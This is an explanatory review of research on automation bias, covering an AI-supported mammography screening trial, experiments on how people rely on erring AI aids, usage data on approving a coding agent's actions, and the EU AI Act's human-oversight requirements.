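With AI, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they could see the AI's marks only after finishing their own reading. They were instructed to recall every woman whose examination the AI flagged as extra high risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

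*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening did not find but which were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

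| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and about the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers, the closest measure of harmful omissions, was 12% lower with AI. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial's main purpose was to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and it did.

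Although screening found 76 extra cancers, there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found later or, in some cases, never have caused trouble. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless.

Despite the instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI flagged as extra high risk, so they did not follow it automatically either. If some of the other women had cancer, the radiologists gave the flag too little weight, but the recall rate alone can't show whether any did.

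### How misled readers can find more cancers

Dratsch and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when the AI is wrong, while the trial shows the overall result across all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. The invented example below has 1,000 cancers and reproduces the trial's overall percentages.

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 850 | 663 (78%) | 748 (88%) |
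| AI does not mark it | 150 | 75 (50%) | 57 (38%) |
| All cancers | 1,000 | 738 (73.8%) | 805 (80.5%) |

Here the AI causes radiologists to miss 18 cancers they would otherwise have found, but helps them find 85 they would have missed, a net gain of 67. An experimenter who tested them only on the 150 unmarked cancers would correctly report serious automation bias, even though the women as a group are better off with the AI.

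False alarms can balance out in a similar way. High scores make radiologists more willing to recall patients, which adds some needless recalls, while low scores make them less willing, which prevents others. Lång and colleagues planned for this by showing the score from the start "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI".

The threshold formula supports their reasoning. The odds against cancer were about 13 to 1 at a score of 10 and about 5,000 to 1 at scores of 1 to 7. If the radiologist's own evidence were independent of the score, the best threshold would be nearly 400 times higher for the low scores. The right adjustment is smaller because the software and the radiologist respond to many of the same features. Some bias towards the score is still correct, and a radiologist who used the same threshold for every examination would rely on the score too little.

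The gain depends on radiologists still looking for cancer when the AI finds none. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines what would happen if AI removed examinations from the radiologists' list. At one setting, it would have removed 223 examinations that contained cancer, including 141 from women whom radiologists had recalled in ordinary practice. The examinations it kept included 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. Even if radiologists had then found all 66, they would have detected 75 fewer cancers overall than in ordinary practice.

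Another way to avoid misleading radiologists is to hide the AI from them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the AI acted as a separate reader, and a high AI score sent an examination to joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that study raised detection by about 4%. The gain was larger in the randomised trial, which might mean that the benefit of showing radiologists the score and marks outweighs the bias it introduces. But the software and screening procedures also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

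### Does the readers' own skill decline?

The trial can't show whether radiologists lose skill by working with AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether to use it, so they all kept reading without it in about half their sessions. They would not get this practice in a clinic that used AI every day. Nearly all of the 16 radiologists also had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read examinations alone.

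If anything, detection with AI improved as the trial went on. After the first 80,000 women it was 20% higher than without AI, and by the end it was 29% higher. Subtracting the earlier results from the final ones gives an advantage of about 57% among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the tool and came to trust it more as they found out what happened to the women they recalled, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the change.

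That feedback is also lopsided, because radiologists soon learn whether a woman they recalled had cancer but may not find out about a woman they didn't recall for a year or two, if ever. They could therefore come to trust the AI too much when it flags nothing. Lång and colleagues warn that good results might lead to over-reliance over time.

Sorting examinations by score also changes how much practice radiologists get at recognising cancer. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year in standard screening sees about 25 of the cancers that screening finds. One who read the same number but only with scores of 1 to 9 would see about five, and with scores of 1 to 7, about one. Radiologists who read only low-scoring examinations might become worse at recognising cancer, and they would be looking for something rare, which is when people search least thoroughly. Rotating all radiologists through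 the high-risk list would be an easy precaution.

Trainees who rely on AI may never learn to read mammograms well themselves. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence in Mammography Interpretation*, trainee radiologists sometimes kept their rating but changed how confident they were in it after seeing the AI's output. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Showing whether this slows their learning would take a follow-up over several years.

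Measuring skill loss directly would mean testing radiologists without AI before they start using it and again some years later. At the normal rate of cancer, a test with 50 cancers would need about 10,000 examinations. A shorter test would need a much higher proportion of cancers, which would change the radiologists' thresholds. It should therefore compare how well they distinguish cancers from healthy tissue (d′), not just how many cancers they miss.

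## AI assistants and the rules that ask people to oversee them

Mammography software does one job, and radiologists have some idea which cancers are hard to see. A general AI assistant writes, calculates, plans and programs, and its users often can't tell from how hard a task looks whether the assistant will succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call this uneven performance "jagged". At the start of 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

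### Mistakes on easy tasks

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied how people respond when an automated aid makes mistakes on easy tasks. Participants searched for targets with the aid's help. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials only or on both easy and difficult trials. People who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

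That reaction makes sense with a human helper, because a colleague who overlooks an obvious target will probably overlook a faint one too. A machine may fail on different items than a person would, so its mistake on an item people find easy is weaker evidence that it will also fail on the hard ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers had arranged for it to fail on one, three or five of them, and the failures were always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

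Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on eight new diagrams. The computer drew a random price for each diagram. Anyone who had bid at least that price paid it, wrote a prompt and received 50 cents if the tool produced the right diagram. The best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought a try was worth, so the bids measure reliance in cents.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
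|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less when there were more errors, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the value of a try fell by 20 cents. They adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, as they did with the older aids. The last column is approximate because participants wrote their own prompts, which could also cause failures.

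The difficulty of the failed tasks made no clear difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.16), and it did not widen when people saw several errors. Three easy-task errors lowered bids about as much as five hard-task errors, but the test treated differences of less than 5 cents as equivalent, and that margin is nearly as large as the whole difference between one error and five. The same test narrowly failed to show that one easy-task error lowered bids about as much as three hard-task errors.

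This result neither supports nor refutes the 2006 finding. Madhavan and colleagues looked at what people did on hard trials after easy errors, while Anthis and colleagues compared bids averaged over all eight diagrams. That average could be the same whether people had learned the pattern and bid less for easy diagrams and more for hard ones, or had lost faith in the tool altogether and bid less for everything. The experiment also can't rule out a gap of 3 cents, which is as large as the effect of two extra errors.

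The pattern was also unusually easy to learn. The demonstrations ran from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the errors came in a row, and participants saw a summary afterwards.

Some of the other results agree with the older study. Errors on easy tasks lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid less than those who saw five on hard tasks. This comparison was exploratory, but people who follow the subject may already expect AI to fail at odd things.

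### An AI that diagnosed dengue too often

An aid can also err mostly in one direction. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) trained two models to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever from their symptoms. They trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on a set in which about 90% of cases were dengue, so the second model diagnosed dengue too often.

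Forty-six people in the UK diagnosed 60 cases with each model, first alone and then after seeing its advice. The researchers chose cases so that each model was right in 30 and wrong in 30. To test for base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is, they also told participants that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

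| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

With the dengue-heavy model, most people stuck to their own answers. Von Felten and colleagues think some had noticed the skew and stopped relying on the model even when it was right. But participants resisted right advice more often than wrong advice, abandoning 25% of their right answers after wrong advice and correcting only 12% of their wrong ones after right advice.

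People also picked up some of the model's bias toward dengue. The dengue-heavy model's advice raised the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by nearly 60%, while the balanced model's advice lowered them by about 20%. As the session went on, people using the dengue-heavy model increasingly chose dengue even before they saw its advice. This happened even though they rejected most of the advice, because the changes they did accept tended to be toward dengue.

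Ignoring the correct advice was less clearly a mistake. Even in the balanced condition, about a third of the patients had dengue, although the instructions had described it as almost unheard of in Europe. A participant who believed the instructions should have rejected nearly every dengue diagnosis. The experiment would then have scored the same decisions as good use of base rates and poor use of correct advice.

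### Overriding advice that is usually right

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each saw 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the listings so that the advice matched the verdict of three car experts 75% of the time.

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases (20.8 of the 30.5 percentage points). They made between 62% and 67% of decisions correctly, depending on what the screen showed, but would have got 75% right if they had always followed the advice.

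About two-thirds of the overrides were wrong, but overriding this advice at random would have been wrong three-quarters of the time. Participants were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, rejecting 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. With advice this good, and both mistakes equally bad, overriding is worthwhile only when a person's own evidence is more than three to one against the advice. Many participants evidently overrode it on weaker evidence.

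Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, which made them accept correct advice more often (75% instead of 70%) but reject wrong advice less often (36% instead of 42%). The effect appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Outside the experiment, two assessments that agree are often more likely to be right, and participants may have been applying that rule where it didn't hold.

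Written explanations also led people to accept correct advice more often and improved the final decisions. They had no detectable effect on how often people caught wrong advice.

### Errors that reviewers don't recognise

Someone who checks an AI's work may look carefully and still not know whether it is right, whereas a person who checked the view from the combine could see whether a deer was there. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the US ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted several kinds of error.

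Workers caught 82% of the figures with errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, nearly a minute each. Telling such reviewers to check more often would do little to help them catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognise.

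Half the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, whether the figures were right or wrong. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The abstract presents the drop in rejections as a harmful shortcut, although accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect either.

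The first three figures were all wrong for half the workers and all correct for the rest. This made no difference to how they treated the other seven, which counts against a strong first-failure effect. But everyone had already seen a wrong example in the instructions, and an error can't lower someone's opinion of an aid unless they recognise it.

About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, accepting fewer wrong figures but rejecting more right ones. Beck and colleagues conclude that sceptics detect errors more reliably. However, four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so a worker who rejected everything would have scored 57% and one who accepted everything 43%. Any tendency to reject figures therefore raised accuracy in this task, though it would lower it with the used-car advice.

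The study also included middle-aged people, whom most earlier comparisons of young and old left out. Workers over 35 let fewer errors through than younger ones, but only those aged 35 to 54 were significantly more accurate overall.

### Opinions that stay where they are

People often report the same opinion of an AI before and after learning that it was wrong. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who had AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

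On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as those of an ideal statistical learner. Counting only the ratings that changed, the figure was about 95%, but this overstates how well people updated their ratings because it excludes every case in which someone should have changed their rating and didn't.

Still, many of the unchanged ratings may have been reasonable. In the learning rule that Biswas and colleagues used as a standard, an opinion of 80% that carries the weight of ten earlier cases rises to only 81.8% after a success. Few people would move a slider for so small a change. A failure lowers the same opinion to 72.7%, which is harder to ignore. Ratings did change more often when the outcome was further from what the person had expected.

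Some participants never changed their rating in all 30 trials, although their ratings were about 30 points off at both the start and end of a task. Everyone else's average error fell from about 31 points to 21.

Confidence, knowledge of AI and a general tendency to trust automation did not predict which sets of ratings would stay flat. People can also change their minds without changing their ratings, so researchers need to see whether people use the AI differently afterwards.

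### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

All these experiments were short, so they can't show how people supervise an AI after months of use. Usage records can help. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on Claude Code, an AI agent that carries out programming tasks in many steps. By default, the agent asked the user to approve each action, but users could switch to automatic approval.

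According to the summary site jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* explains this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop reviewing every action and step in only when needed.

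A request for approval prompts the user to look, as an alarm does. With automatic approval, the user has to notice trouble without a prompt, which took far more checking in the combine simulator. The data show that users move towards this harder kind of supervision as they gain experience, but not how well they do it.

The higher interruption rate has several possible explanations. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual, which would be good supervision. But users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, while users on automatic approval have to interrupt, perhaps after the agent has done some damage. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work.

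The rise in automatic approval also has several possible causes. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that some users may be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and warns that manual review "can become habitual". That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests, including all 10 harmful ones, approves 97%, and so does a reviewer who refuses 30 at random and stops, on average, fewer than one of the harmful ones.

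Anthropic also reports that its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, but a weak human check could well be worse than a good automatic one. To learn whether experience makes people better supervisors, researchers would have to plant harmful actions among harmless ones and compare how many of the harmful actions new and experienced users stop.

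### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, credit scoring and asylum cases. Under Article 14, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits and to override or stop it. When the Act was adopted in 2024, these duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

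Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt that it will work as written. One problem is who has to act, because the provider controls the software and instructions, but the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) controls workload, training and staffing. Article 26 tells deployers to appoint competent, trained overseers with real authority but doesn't mention automation bias. They argue that courts could and should read the two articles together, so that deployers have to address the causes they control.

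The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision doesn't prove that someone was biased. An expert might find signs of bias in the records, such as approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the case.

People often disagree about the right answer. Suppose a hiring system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. Its provider has promised that every group's invitation rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's, but the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. An overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such percentages, so it would be hard to prove that an overseer who accepted the list had over-relied on the system.

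Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers can exempt their own systems from Article 14 by deciding that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports a human decision. But a person using such a system may be just as likely to over-rely on it.

They fear that some providers will treat printing a warning as enough to meet the duty. They would prefer technical standards that refer to current research. Testing each oversight arrangement experimentally would be the most convincing check, but they expect lawmakers to find that too expensive to require for every system.

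### Would awareness be enough?

The earlier experiments suggest that a notice alone would do little to help people catch what a system misses. Explaining both kinds of error to Skitka's students reduced only their commission errors, and a warning alone left the Berlin trainees poorly prepared for their first miss. Neither experiment used the Act's wording or a present-day AI system.

Awareness also doesn't help an overseer identify which output to doubt. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an overseer who checks every tenth case has a one-in-ten chance of checking the one with the error. An employer who wants that error caught has to pay for about 1,000 checks, and the overseer's awareness doesn't reduce that number.

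The Act's phrase about relying on "the output" fits wrong recommendations better than missing ones. If software flags suspicious benefit claims for an official to examine, the official can doubt the claims it flags, but no one may ever see the fraudulent claims it misses. A lawyer could argue that the absence of a flag is also an output, but awareness wouldn't help the official examine a claim they never receive. Someone would have to sample the unflagged claims to find the missed fraud.

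A warning against over-reliance can also reduce reliance among people who already rely too little. The used-car buyers rejected too much good advice, while the emissions reviewers accepted many wrong figures. Both groups would have benefited more from knowing how often each kind of output was wrong than from such a warning. The Act requires technical documentation on accuracy, including accuracy for particular groups of people, so some of this information should exist. Overseers would still need it in a form they can apply to each case.

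### What human overseers add

Article 14 warns only against relying too much on AI, which Laux and Ruschemeier read as a choice to tolerate some human error to keep decisions in human hands. That choice can be defended even though participants' overrides in the used-car study were wrong about 2.1 times as often as they were right. If accepting bad advice did more than 2.1 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, those overrides would still have done more good than harm. A car buyer may see no such difference, but an official who lets a wrongful refusal of asylum stand could easily do far more than twice the harm of one who overturns a correct refusal.

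People can also make the combined result more accurate, as the radiologists in the Swedish trial did with a good aid. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found the same in trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless its team had muted it. On others, the humans answered first, then saw suggestions from two agents and decided together.

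The mixed teams did better than either the humans or the agents alone. They missed correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and let a wrong suggestion replace their own right answer in 1.7%. In 5.5% of cases, they found the right answer when neither the humans nor the agents had it at first. With practice, their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

Muting, a simple form of oversight, helped eight of the nine teams score more than they would have with their agents always active. Those eight gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have added. They tended to mute late, with 73% of mutings coming after the best moment, often when the agent had already lost them points.

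Agreement misled these experts much as it had misled the car buyers. When one agent repeated the team's own wrong answer, teams failed to use a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. When humans and AI disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was hardly better than chance at indicating who was right, so it didn't help. But explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped people give up wrong answers.

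These were favourable conditions for human oversight. The players were experts, and they could watch the agents succeed or fail during games throughout the tournament, whereas someone overseeing credit decisions may wait years for such feedback. The organisers had commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since overtaken, and a stronger agent would leave fewer errors for its human teammates to catch.
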